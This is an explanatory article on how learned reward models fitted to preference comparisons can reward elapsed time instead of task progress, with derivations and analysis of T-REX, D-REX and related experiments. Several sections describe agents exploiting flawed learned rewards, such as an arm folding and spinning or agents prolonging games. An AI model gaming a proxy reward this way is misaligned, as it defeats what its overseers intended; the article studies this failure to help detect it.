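# Elapsed time as a shortcut in learned reward models

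## Learned rewards and how they are tested against preferences

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible, where reward is a number assigned to each moment. For many tasks nobody knows how to write a formula for that number, so engineers collect judgements about which of two pieces of behaviour is better and fit a function to them, usually a neural network. The agent then trains on the output of this function, which is called a learned reward or reward model. To test the function, the engineers hold back some of the judgements from the fitting and count how often it ranks the two pieces in the order the judge chose.

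A function that contains no information about the task can pass this test. For example, a rater might compare two-second clips from different attempts by a robot to load plates into a rack. The clip from later in its attempt usually shows more plates in the rack, and the rater usually prefers it. A function that ignores the picture and returns the current step number always gives the later clip a higher total, so it agrees with the rater on most pairs. It would give the same total to a robot that had spent those steps waving an empty gripper. The same problem arises if the judge is a program that counts the plates in each frame.

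Measurements from 2026 show how closely elapsed time can track task progress. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026), a study of robot controllers with memory, includes a predictor that estimates from the timestep alone how many repetitions of a movement a robot has completed. It was right 89% of the time on one task and 80% on another, roughly twice as often as a constant guess. Those tests used demonstrations, which proceed at a steady pace with almost no idle stretches. Progress is less regular when robots fail, but in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), Liang, Lin and colleagues collected 1,117 videos of real robots, including failures and retries, and about nine in ten changes in task state were still gains. A rule that always predicts "rising" therefore beat half of the specialised single-camera models in their study, on a measure that gives rises and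 falls equal weight.

A learned reward model can predict progress better than elapsed time does. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scored reward predictors in five text-based environments by their distance from a true progress score, where 0 is perfect. A baseline that rises with each step had an error of 0.540, against 0.738 for a trained critic. The critic was a weak comparison, since an output with no correlation to the truth scores about 0.71. A reward model with training data from all five environments had an error of 0.282. These figures show that time predicts achievement, but they don't measure the rate of agreement with preferences.

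### Episodes, segments and returns

An episode is one complete run of a task, divided into numbered timesteps. At each timestep, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a game screen, and picks an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. A trajectory is the record of the states and actions in one episode, and a segment is a stretch of consecutive timesteps from a trajectory. The return of a segment or episode is the sum of its rewards.

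Fixed-length episodes always last the same number of steps, while variable-length episodes can end early through success or failure, as when a simulator stops a run because the robot has fallen over. An early ending therefore gives the agent information beyond any human feedback. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted their agents to be guided only by human feedback, so they removed variable-length episodes. In the robot simulations, they replaced the early stop with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. In the Atari games, they still reset the game after a loss but hid the reset from the agent, so it in effect played one continuous episode.

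### Fitting a reward to comparisons

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (Christiano et al., 2017) is the usual starting point for learning rewards from preferences with deep networks. Earlier researchers had learned from ratings and rankings, mostly in small domains or with hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues gave the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where people recognise success at once but would struggle to define it as a function of a robot's sensors. Demonstrations help only where a person can perform the task, and having people score every moment of the agent's behaviour would take far too long, since an agent may need thousands of hours of experience.

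Their procedure runs three processes at once. The agent acts and improves its policy using the current learned reward. The system picks pairs of one- to two-second segments from that behaviour and shows them to a person, who marks one as better, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. The reward network is fitted to the answers collected so far. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. With 700 answers per task, the agents performed almost as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, and 900 were enough to teach a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips. In other runs, a program with access to the true reward supplied the answers, and such synthetic labels remain common in experiments. Comparisons can also come from a ranking of whole demonstrations, as in T-REX.

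Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, give a reason to have raters compare clips rather than score each one. They cite psychological findings that people make relative judgements more easily and with less variance, partly because they don't have to remember an absolute scale, which can drift. Christiano and colleagues also tested the alternative by fitting the network to the true total reward of each segment. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, where the size of rewards varies a lot, but neither method was consistently better on Atari.

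To get from comparisons to numbers, one needs an assumption about how returns produce choices. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, a rule from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Write $R_A$ and $R_B$ for the sums of the learned reward over segments A and B. The probability that the judge prefers A is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}.$$

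If A has a return of 3 and B a return of 2, this comes to 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or 0.73. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$L = -\sum \big[\mu \ln P(A \succ B) + (1-\mu)\ln P(B \succ A)\big],$$

where the sum runs over all comparisons and $\mu$ is 1 if the judge chose A, 0 if the judge chose B, and ½ for a tie. In the example the loss is 0.31 if the judge chose A and 1.31 if the judge chose B. After a tie it is 0.81, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.69 if the two returns were equal. Christiano and colleagues added a correction for careless answers. They assumed that a rater answers at random one time in ten, which turns the 0.73 into 0.71.

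The probability depends only on the difference between the two returns. Adding 10 to the reward of every step in two ten-step segments raises their returns from 3 and 2 to 103 and 102, but the probability stays at 0.73. The overall level of a learned reward is therefore arbitrary when segments have equal lengths, as they usually do. That level can still matter a great deal to an agent whose episodes may end early.

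The formula also doesn't identify which steps mattered. When the judge chooses A, the loss pushes up the reward of every timestep in A by the same amount and pushes down the reward of every timestep in B, whether or not anything happened in them. The model can fit the choice by assigning reward to any visible feature that separates the two clips, such as plates in the rack or how much time has elapsed.

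The assumption that people judge a clip by the reward inside it has a further problem. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) describe a task that deducts 1 point per step until the agent reaches a goal. Any two clips of two steps each have a return of −2, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts indifference, even if one clip heads for the goal and the other away from it. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer the clip that heads for the goal. They propose modelling choices by regret instead. In a task without randomness, a clip's regret is the best return available from its first state, minus the sum of the reward collected along the way and the best return still available from its last state. On human judgements from a grid-world game, regret predicted choices better than the plain sum of rewards. This is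 only one fairly simple domain, but any rater who considers where a clip ends up is judging more than the reward within it.

Developers now routinely use preference-trained rewards to build language models. The two items being compared are whole answers to the same prompt, and the loss is the same. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes the classical pipeline, in which developers first fit a reward model to the labelled pairs and then train the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for drifting far from where it started. A popular variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and trains on the pairs directly. Developers also use reward models after training, to pick the best of several candidate answers.

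### Preference accuracy

The usual test score is preference accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the learned reward gives the preferred item the higher return. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, define it with a tie counting one half:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum \Big(\mathbb{1}[R^+ > R^-] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[R^+ = R^-]\Big),$$

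with $R^+$ the return of the preferred item, $R^-$ that of the other, and $N$ the number of pairs. A model that gets 150 of 200 pairs right, 40 wrong and ties on 10 has an accuracy of 0.775. A constant function ties everywhere and scores 0.5, the same as a coin on average. The convention is not universal. Bewley and colleagues count a tie as an error, which would give the constant function zero. For a function of time alone this is no small matter, since it ties on any two equal-length segments that start at the same step.

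The measure is still standard. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of reward models for language, applies it to 24 model configurations, alongside two stricter tests. A high score shows that the network has learned something that carries over to comparisons it never saw. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) uses it this way, to rule out too little data, too small a network or poor regularisation. A high score does not establish that the learned reward has captured what the judge cares about or that an agent can safely train on it, though people often read it that way. Tien and colleagues tested that reading with 52,326 synthetic preferences per task, and it failed on all three of their simulated robot tasks.

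| Task (Tien and colleagues) | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with an arm | 0.966 | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 0.976 | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 0.928 | 1% | 97% |

In the reaching task, the agent folded its arm and spun. It was optimising the learned reward, which gave this behaviour a return of 45.0 and the competent policy 3.4. Accuracy on held-out pairs could not reveal the fault because those pairs came from the same pool of behaviour as the training pairs. A cue that correlates with success in that pool works equally well on both sets, and it may stop correlating with success only when an agent begins to pursue it.

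Other work finds that predicting preferences more accurately does not always lead to better policies. In two of three simulated aircraft tasks, Bewley and colleagues found that small decision trees predicted the direction of preferences better than neural networks did, but did not produce better policies. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which covers over 100 reward models for language, reports that choosing the top scorer on the benchmark does not guarantee a good model after training, because the result also depends on whether the reward model and the trained model share a lineage. High accuracy is therefore some evidence that a learned reward is good, but it measures only how well the reward ranks a particular collection of behaviour.

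### Reward, value and progress

A network that scores moments of an episode may be estimating reward, value or progress, and researchers have used the word "reward" for all three. Suppose the plate-loading robot has four plates to load and earns 1 on each step in which it places one. While the arm carries the third plate, the reward for the current step is 0. The value is the return the agent can still expect under its policy, which is 2 if the policy never drops a plate. Progress is the fraction of the task already complete, which is 0.5. Once the fourth plate is in the rack, progress is 1 and value is 0.

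Here value falls as progress rises, but that depends on the reward. Suppose the robot instead receives a reward of 1 only on completion, and each step of delay shrinks a future reward by 1% (a discount factor of 0.99). The value is then 0.61 when completion is 50 steps away and 0.90 when it is 10 steps away. Value now rises towards the end of a successful episode, much as progress does, so the two are easy to confuse on a plot. They respond differently when something goes wrong. Dropping a plate lowers progress at once, but the value may barely change if the policy is good at picking plates up again.

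The three appear together most often in robotics. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that progress models are appealing because a success signal at the end of an episode does not show whether a robot's current behaviour is advancing the task, stalling or undoing earlier work. Liang and colleagues surveyed 114 methods called reward models and found that their outputs included success probabilities, completion percentages, preference scores and expected returns. Some systems produce several outputs, such as *Robometer* (2026), which uses one network to predict which of two trajectories is better, how far along each frame is, and whether the task is done.

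*TimeRewarder* (2025), which learns from expert videos to estimate how far apart in time two observations are, builds on the idea that the reward for a step should be the change in progress from one observation to the next. Ignoring discounting, the return of a segment is then the progress made within it. Using the progress score itself as the reward can rank segments differently. Suppose a robot idles at a progress score of 0.8 in one ten-step segment, and a robot advances evenly from 0.1 to 0.5 in another. Summing the scores gives 8 for the idle robot and 3 for the working one, whereas summing the changes gives 0 and 0.4.

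The same arithmetic applies to the step counter, a function that returns $t/T$ at step $t$ of a $T$-step episode. If the output is used as the reward, the later of two equal-length segments always has the higher return, so the function agrees with every judge who favours later segments. If the output is treated as progress and the reward is the change in output from one step to the next, every step has a reward of $1/T$, all equal-length segments tie, and preference accuracy drops to 0.5.

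## When a reward that only counts timesteps predicts preferences correctly

A reward that depends only on the timestep and rises with it is an elapsed-time reward. The simplest version is a straight line,

$$r(t) = \alpha t + \beta, \qquad \alpha > 0,$$

where $t$ is the timestep, counted from 0, $\alpha$ is the amount the reward grows per step and $\beta$ is the reward at the start of the episode. The step counter $t/T$ is the case with $\alpha = 1/T$ and $\beta = 0$. Nothing the agent does affects this reward, except by making the episode longer or shorter.

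Take a segment of $L$ steps that starts at step $a$. Its timesteps run from $a$ to $a+L-1$ and add up to $La + L(L-1)/2$, so its return is

$$R_a = \alpha\left[La + \tfrac{L(L-1)}{2}\right] + \beta L.$$

A segment of the same length that starts at step $b$ has the same return with $b$ in place of $a$. Subtracting one from the other removes $\beta$ and everything else the two segments share:

$$R_b - R_a = \alpha L (b-a).$$

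The prediction depends only on the segments' start times. If two 50-step segments start 20 steps apart and $\alpha = 0.001$, the later one's total reward is higher by 0.001 × 50 × 20 = 1, and the Bradley–Terry model gives a 0.73 probability that the judge prefers it. If they start 500 steps apart, the difference is 25 and the probability is nearly 1.

Preference accuracy depends only on which segment has the higher return, so every positive $\alpha$ gives the same accuracy on equal-length segments. Any reward that keeps increasing with time, even unevenly, also gives that accuracy, because each step of the later segment has a higher reward than the matching step of the earlier one, so the later segment has the higher return.

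The training loss is more sensitive to the size of the return difference. If the later segment's return is 25 higher but the judge picks the earlier one, the loss on that pair is 25, against 0.69 for a function that gives both segments the same return. If the judge prefers the later segment in 80% of pairs with a given gap between start times, the average loss on those pairs is lowest when the return difference is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Training therefore favours a steep slope when time reliably predicts the judge's choices and a slope near zero when it doesn't predict them.

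### Five ways to form the pairs

How well time predicts the choices depends heavily on how the engineers form the pairs. Labels often come from a ranking of whole episodes, with each segment inheriting its episode's rank. The T-REX method in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) labels segments this way. The table assumes such labels except in its last row, where the label comes from the order of the frames. A tie counts as half a correct prediction. All the accuracies are derived from the formula for $r(t)$, not measured.

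| How the pairs are formed | Accuracy of the elapsed-time reward (derived) |
|---|---|
| Whole episodes of equal length | 50%, since every pair ties |
| Whole episodes of unequal length, with β ≥ 0 | 100% where the longer episode is better, 0% where the shorter one is |
| Equal-length segments with independent random starts, from equally long episodes | 50% |
| The same, with starts uniform on 0–1,000 in the better episode and 0–400 in the worse one | 80% |
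| Equal-length segments, where the better one never starts earlier (1,000 possible starts) | 99.6% |
| A later frame against an earlier frame of one successful episode | 100% |

When a pair consists of two whole episodes of equal length, both start at step 0 and contain the same timesteps, so a reward that only counts timesteps gives them identical returns. Its 50% accuracy comes entirely from the scoring convention for ties. Brown and colleagues used nearly whole episodes for the racing game Enduro because rewards learned from short clips had not enabled an agent to score any points. They cropped up to five frames from the start of each episode, then kept one frame in every three to six. These random edits break the exact ties but have nothing to do with which episode is better, so elapsed time still gets about half of such pairs right if the episodes are equally long.

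**Whole episodes of unequal length.** If one episode lasts $T_1$ steps and a shorter one lasts $T_2$, the difference in return is

$$R_1 - R_2 = (T_1 - T_2)\left[\tfrac{\alpha\,(T_1+T_2-1)}{2} + \beta\right].$$

The longer episode has the higher total reward if $\beta$ is zero or positive, but a sufficiently negative $\beta$ reverses this. With $\alpha = 0.001$ and lengths of 1,000 and 400 timesteps, the reversal happens when $\beta$ falls below about −0.70.

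Comparisons of equal-length segments contain no information about $\beta$, so something other than the preferences has to set it. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to an average of zero, partly for this reason. If the elapsed-time reward is set to average zero over a thousand-step episode, the longer of two episodes gets the higher total reward only if their lengths add up to more than 1,000 steps. An episode of 1,000 steps then beats one of 400, but one of 400 loses to one of 100. The accuracy of a time-based reward on whole episodes can therefore depend on a convention chosen without regard to the judge's preferences.

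When $\beta$ is not negative, the result depends on why episodes end. The documentation of imitation, a software library for imitation and reward learning, compares two standard tasks. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart and the episode ends when the pole falls, so longer episodes are better. In MountainCar, the episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, so shorter episodes are better. An elapsed-time reward therefore ranks every pair of episodes of different lengths correctly in CartPole and incorrectly in MountainCar. According to the documentation, a reward learner can solve either task by learning a single bit, the sign of the reward. The library therefore does not allow preference-based rewards to be trained on episodes of varying length by default.

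When two episodes are equally long and segments of equal length are drawn from them with independent random starts, the segment from the better episode is as likely to start earlier as later, so elapsed time predicts the preference no better than chance. Brown and colleagues formed pairs this way for their simulated walking robots, drawing 5,000 random pairs of 50-step segments from 1,000-step episodes. If the starts were uniform, an elapsed-time reward would have an expected accuracy of 50% on those pairs, and its measured accuracy would rarely differ from that by more than 1.4 percentage points.

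Unequal episodes change this. Suppose the better episode allows starts from 0 to 1,000 and the worse one only from 0 to 400. In 60% of pairs the better segment starts after step 400, so it is certain to be the later one. In the other 40% both starts are uniform on the same range, and the better segment is later half the time. The accuracy is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, or in general

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{n}{2m},$$

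where $m$ is the range of starts in the better episode and $n$ is the shorter range in the worse one. Here that is 1 − 400/(2 × 1,000). If the better episode is the short one, the same calculation gives 20%.

These figures don't apply when a rater judges clips by where they end, as people usually do in goal-reaching tasks according to *SP3O* (2026), a method that learns from segment preferences without a reward model. Elapsed time can then look accurate if the episodes are equally long. Suppose two robots load plates at steady speeds, one at a fraction $s$ of the other's, in episodes too short for either to finish. The rater sees one clip from each, with independent random starts, and picks the one that ends with more work done. Elapsed time predicts the wrong choice only when the slower robot's clip comes later but still ends with less work done. This happens in $(1-s)/2$ of pairs, so the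 accuracy is $(1+s)/2$, which is 100% for equally fast robots and 75% when one is half as fast. If the clips had inherited their episodes' ranks instead, elapsed time would have been 50% accurate on the same clips.

**The better segment never starts earlier.** Brown and colleagues applied this rule to seven Atari games. Suppose there are $N$ possible starts, the worse segment's start is uniform over all of them, and the better segment's start is uniform from that point on. The elapsed-time reward can then never be wrong. It can only tie, when both segments start at the same step. A worse segment with $k$ possible starts left, counting its own, ties with probability $1/k$, so the share of ties is

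$$\frac{1}{N}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}\right).$$

With $N$ = 1,000 possible starts, ties make up 0.75% of pairs. Half of those count as errors, so accuracy is 99.6%. It drops to 97.4% with 100 possible starts and to 85.4% with 10. If the engineers instead drew both starts independently and discarded every pair that broke the rule, ties at $N$ = 1,000 would fall to 0.2% and accuracy would rise to 99.9%.

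This derivation doesn't depend on the task. If someone had ranked the episodes by tossing a coin, the rule would still place the "better" segment later, and elapsed time would still be right on 99.6% of pairs. Elapsed time would also be right in a race, where taking longer is worse. The agreement comes from how the engineers chose the pairs, so a high score on those pairs is no evidence that later moments in the game are better.

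**A later frame against an earlier one.** *Rank2Reward* (Yang, Tjia and colleagues, 2024) needs no judge. It takes two frames from one expert video, labels the later one as preferred, and fits a score to these labels with the Bradley–Terry model. Elapsed time predicts 100% of the labels because it is the rule that generated them. A judge would agree with all of them only if the expert never stalls or loses ground, and Yang and colleagues explicitly assume that the demonstrations are optimal and make monotonic progress. They also observe that an agent would exploit a score fitted only to expert frames, so they combine it with a classifier that separates expert behaviour from the agent's own.

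### Survival tasks

Reliance on time is a shortcut only if time is a proxy for something else. In CartPole, the agent's goal is to survive for as many steps as possible, so a reward that rises with time tracks the right quantity. Such a reward also ranks all complete episodes correctly if $\beta$ is not negative.

Predicting preferences correctly does not make an elapsed-time reward equivalent to the true reward, which is the same for every step survived. An elapsed-time reward is larger for late steps than for early ones, so it favours gambles on episode length. With $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0$, an episode that is certain to last 500 steps has a return of 125. An even chance of 100 or 850 steps has an expected return of 183, although the average survival is only 475 steps. Preferences between pairs of finished episodes would never show this difference, because the length of each episode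 is already known.

The agreement also depends on the episode ending when the pole falls. Suppose the engineers let every episode run for 1,000 steps, with the pole lying flat after a fall. Counting timesteps would then give every episode the same total. Within an episode where the pole fell at step 300, a judge who still wants the pole upright will prefer any frame that shows it standing to any frame that shows it down. The standing frame always comes earlier, so elapsed time would rank all of these pairs wrongly.

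### Races

*DERAIL* (2020) includes two diagnostic tasks that differ only in their reward, which is +1 per step in the first and −1 per step in the second. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or move to a final state and end the episode early. An observer who saw only the states and moves could not tell the tasks apart, but longer episodes are better in the first and worse in the second. On whole episodes, an elapsed-time reward with $\beta \geq 0$ therefore has an accuracy of 100% in the first task and 0% in the second.

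A race to a goal resembles the version that deducts a point per step when a rater compares whole runs. The runner with the shortest episode wins, so the rater prefers less elapsed time. But a rater comparing two moments of the same run will usually prefer the later one, because the runner is nearer the finish. A reward that increases with elapsed time can therefore predict 0% of preferences between whole runs and close to 100% of preferences between moments, even though the rater wants the same thing in both cases.

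How the rater judges a clip also matters. In the task from Knox and colleagues that deducts a point per step, a program that labels clips by return would call two clips of equal length a tie if neither reached the goal. A person who looked at where each clip ended would often pick the later one. That person's preferences would make elapsed time look informative, even though the aim of the task is to use as little time as possible.

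Whether longer games indicate better play can also depend on the player's skill. Brown and colleagues found that their learned reward for Pong gave higher values to long games without a significant win or loss. They attribute this to overfitting to poor demonstrations, the best of which lost by 6 points. In Pong the first side to reach 21 points wins, so a very weak player loses quickly and a slightly better one holds out for longer, but a strong player also finishes quickly, by winning. Longer games therefore indicate better play among weak players like those in the demonstrations, but not among stronger ones. This is a plausible explanation for the Pong result, though Brown and colleagues did not test whether game length was the cause.

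### Tasks with setbacks

An elapsed-time reward can't reflect lost progress, because elapsed time never falls. *Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that assembles a model aeroplane in nine subtasks. It has completed six and is halfway through inserting a screw, so its progress is 6.5/9, or 0.72. If it drops the screw, it loses only the work on the insertion, and its progress falls to 6/9, or 0.67. An elapsed-time reward keeps rising through the drop. It also rises as fast while the robot repeatedly misaligns the screw as it does during a clean insertion.

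A judge doesn't need such exact numbers to notice the error. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cup that slips from a robot's gripper on the way to a shelf and lands back on the table. It is hard to say how much progress remains, but the state is clearly worse than it was just before the drop.

Even so, one setback barely affects accuracy on randomly chosen pairs of frames. Suppose a robot works steadily through a 1,000-step episode but at step 500 loses the last 100 steps' worth of work and has to redo it. Elapsed time misorders a pair only if the frames are on opposite sides of the drop and fewer than 100 steps apart. Only about 1% of randomly chosen pairs meet both conditions, so elapsed time is still 99% accurate. Among pairs exactly 50 steps apart, the share misordered rises to 5.3%. In general, the share of all pairs misordered is $(d/T)^2$, where $d$ is the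 number of steps of work lost and $T$ is the length of the episode, as long as the drop is at least $d$ steps from either end.

Data from a real robot show a similar contrast. *UR-VC* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied 150 episodes of a two-armed robot flattening and folding garments, where a slipping grasp can put wrinkles back into smoothed cloth. It estimated the progress in each frame from when similar-looking states occurred in other episodes. Over intervals of about 1.7 seconds, 13.4% of frames showed a clear loss of progress, yet overall the estimates correlated at 0.98 with elapsed time. The method forces part of that agreement, because it cannot move any estimate by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 13.4% also comes from estimated progress rather than human judgement, so it is only a rough guide to how often time would mislead on close comparisons.

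Setbacks and stalls are common even in successful runs. Nie and colleagues annotated real-robot recordings from several sources and kept 25,592 successful runs. Of these, 7,663 (30%) contained a stall or a setback. The share ranged from 14% in AutoEval, a large collection, to 54% in RoboArena, another large one. The robots were mostly running learned policies, so expert demonstrations may well be cleaner. But these figures make it hard to assume that a later frame of a successful run is always better.

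Setbacks make elapsed time a worse predictor of preferences, but stalls do not. If a robot advances steadily for half of an episode and then does nothing useful, a judge of progress is indifferent between frames from the idle half and prefers the later frame in every other pair, so elapsed time predicts every preference correctly. If the robot instead drops everything at the halfway point and never recovers, elapsed time is right on the quarter of pairs that fall before the drop and wrong on the half that straddle it. The judge is indifferent on the remaining quarter, so elapsed time predicts one in three of the judge's preferences correctly.

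## How a reward network can read the time from the screen

Most reward networks score an observation without receiving the timestep, but the score can still track time if the observation contains a time cue, which is anything that lets one estimate the timestep. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Bricks don't come back until the wall is cleared, so before then a frame with 20 missing bricks is later in the game than a frame with 5. A network that gives emptier walls higher scores therefore also gives later frames higher scores.

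A cue can also fail to track elapsed time. If the player never launches the ball, the wall stays whole, so frame 5,000 looks like frame 5.

### How T-REX formed its pairs

T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation) starts from poor demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It fits a reward that explains the ranking, then trains an agent on that reward in the hope of outplaying every demonstration. For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues recorded 12 full episodes from agents at different stages of training and ranked them by true score. Twelve episodes give only 66 pairs, so they cut the episodes into segments to get more training data. For seven of the games, they formed 6,000 pairs of equal-length segments, each 50 to 100 observations long. An observation was a stack of four frames, which shows how things are moving but not how long the game has lasted.

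Brown and colleagues found that the start-time rule, under which the better episode's segment never starts earlier than the worse episode's, worked better than choosing both segments at random. They suggested two likely reasons. First, the rule removes pairs that compare a late part of a worse episode with an early part of a better one. In Breakout, such a pair might compare a wall missing 15 bricks with an untouched wall and label the untouched wall as better. Second, the rule encourages rewards that keep rising as the player makes progress.

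Both reasons are sensible when later frames show more progress. But the rule constrains only timesteps, so a step counter alone would pick the preferred segment in nearly every pair, whatever the ranking. The rule also makes early frames more common in rejected segments and late frames more common in preferred ones. Suppose two episodes are equally long and the segments are short, with each start drawn uniformly from the timesteps the rule allows. When sampled, a frame from a tenth of the way through an episode is in the rejected segment about nine times in ten, and a frame from nine-tenths of the way through is in the preferred segment about seven times in ten. Since training raises the scores of frames in preferred segments and lowers the rest, any visible feature that is more common late in a game tends to gain reward.

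The cue doesn't have to be precise. Suppose the picture reveals only which of $K$ equal stages of the episode a segment comes from. A reward that rises from stage to stage ranks a pair correctly if the two segments come from different stages, and ties if they come from the same one. Ignoring segments that straddle a boundary, its accuracy under the rule is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\ln K}{2} - \frac{\ln (K!)}{2K}.$$

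This comes to 67% for a network that can only distinguish the first half of a game from the second, 80% for one that can distinguish quarters, and 90% for one that can distinguish tenths.

### What the masks hid and what they left

Brown and colleagues covered the score and the number of lives in every game to stop the network from simply looking at the score, for instance by recognising how many digits it had. In some games they also covered other displays. These masks removed some time cues, because scores tend to rise and lives tend to run out as a game goes on, but other cues remained visible. The third column below is an inference from how the games work, since Brown and colleagues did not test for time cues. The last column gives the best of three training runs, averaged over 30 games.

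| Game | Masked besides score and lives | Possible time cue still visible | Best demonstration | Agent trained with T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Sector number, enemy ships left | None obvious | 1,332 | 3,335.7 |
| Breakout | Nothing | Bricks left | 32 | 221.3 |
| Enduro | Lower half of dashboard, with race position | Odometer, lighting | 84 | 586.8 |
| Hero | Power level, inventory | Part of the maze in view | 13,235 | 0 |
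| Pong | Nothing | None obvious | −6 | −2.0 |
| Q*bert | Nothing | Colour of the stairs | 800 | 32,345.8 |
| Seaquest | Oxygen meter, divers found | None obvious | 600 | 747.3 |
| Space Invaders | Nothing | Aliens left, damage to barriers | 600 | 1,032.5 |

In Breakout, the mask hid the digits of the score, but the wall shows almost the same information because the player scores by breaking bricks. The remaining bricks therefore show both elapsed time and achievement. An agent can make the picture look later only by breaking more bricks, which may be why the reward worked so well there. The odometer in Enduro is similar, since it climbs as the race goes on but is also higher at any given moment for a faster car.

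### Evidence for and against a clock

Brown and colleagues searched recorded episodes for the observations with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. A network that rewarded only elapsed time would give the opening frame the lowest reward in every game. In Breakout, the lowest-scored observation has no bricks missing, and in Space Invaders it comes from the very start of the game. Both results are as consistent with a reward for destroying bricks and aliens as with a reward for elapsed time.

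In other games, elapsed time explains the network's scores poorly. The lowest-scored observation in Beam Rider shows an enemy shot destroying the player's ship, the one in Seaquest shows an enemy about to hit the submarine, and the one in Enduro shows the player's car falling behind. These scores depend on what is happening in the game. In Space Invaders, the highest-scored observation shows the protective barriers intact and all the aliens gone, which never happened in the demonstrations. Shots wear the barriers away during play, so a network that estimated time from them should have favoured damaged ones.

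An agent's high game score is weaker evidence that the learned reward tracks the game's true score. In Q*bert, the learned reward predicted true scores poorly on new episodes, yet the agent scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration. The agent had found a repeatable way to earn points by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown.

D-REX, a follow-up method, creates its own ranking by imitating a demonstrator and then adding more and more random actions, on the assumption that more randomness means worse play. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) compared D-REX with an agent whose only reward was +1 at every timestep. That agent beat the best demonstration in three of seven games, scoring 5,583.5 against 2,216 in Beam Rider, 68.85 against 59 in Breakout and 17,073.75 against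 850 in Q*bert. An agent can therefore outplay its demonstrations in these games when it is rewarded only for continuing to play.

The learned D-REX reward still did better than a constant reward of +1 per step in every game except Pong. The gap was widest in Enduro (247.9 against 0) and Seaquest (801 against 1), where a player can make an episode last indefinitely by doing nothing. So the learned rewards were more than a survival bonus, at least in those games.

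An experiment with unreliable rankings, however, hints that the reward network may have used elapsed time in Beam Rider. Brown and colleagues paid online workers to compare the T-REX demonstrations in pairs and used the majority vote as the label. In Beam Rider, only 63.0% of the labels matched the true scores, but the trained agent scored 3,457.2, slightly more than with the correct ranking. In Enduro, 58.6% of the labels were correct, and the agent's score fell from 586.8 to 0.03. Beam Rider used the start-time rule and Enduro did not. Under that rule, elapsed time predicts the label even when the label is wrong, which could explain why bad labels did so little harm in Beam Rider. But a reward of +1 per step also works well in Beam Rider, and the two games had different labels, so the comparison is not a controlled test.

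### Pong and the reward for every extra step

The masked Pong screen has no obvious time cue that could explain why the reward favors long, indecisive games. Four frames show a ball and two paddles, and nothing on the court accumulates as the game goes on.

The way the agent received its reward suggests another explanation. Brown and colleagues passed the network's output through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, before giving it to the agent. Every additional timestep therefore earned a positive reward, whatever was on the screen. That alone could make an agent prolong its games. The D-REX experiments support this idea, since an agent rewarded with +1 per step lost by 5.3 points in Pong, while one trained on the learned reward lost by 9.5. The sigmoid can't explain a preference already present in the network's raw output, though. Such a preference would need another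 cause, such as the weak players in the demonstrations.

Hero was the only outright failure, with a score of 0. Brown and colleagues attribute this to poor extrapolation and the complexity of the game, in which a character moves through a maze, blows up walls and rescues people. T-REX also failed with human demonstrations of Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman, which also require maze navigation. These results do not show that elapsed time caused the failures.

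Bayesian REX, described in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020), makes it possible to separate a reward for every step from a reward that rises with time. It reuses the 12 T-REX demonstrations for five of the games and finds many reward functions that fit the ranking, instead of one. In part of its training, the network predicts how many timesteps separate two frames of the same demonstration. The stated purpose is to make the network encode long-term progress, but this task trains it directly to extract time cues.

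The experiment then tested the fitted rewards on players that did nothing. In Beam Rider, an idle player survived for 99,994 steps, until the emulator timed out, and scored 0. Its predicted return, averaged over the fitted rewards, was 102.5. The strongest of four partly trained players had a true score of 2,586.7 in a game of 2,965 steps, but its predicted return was 57.6.

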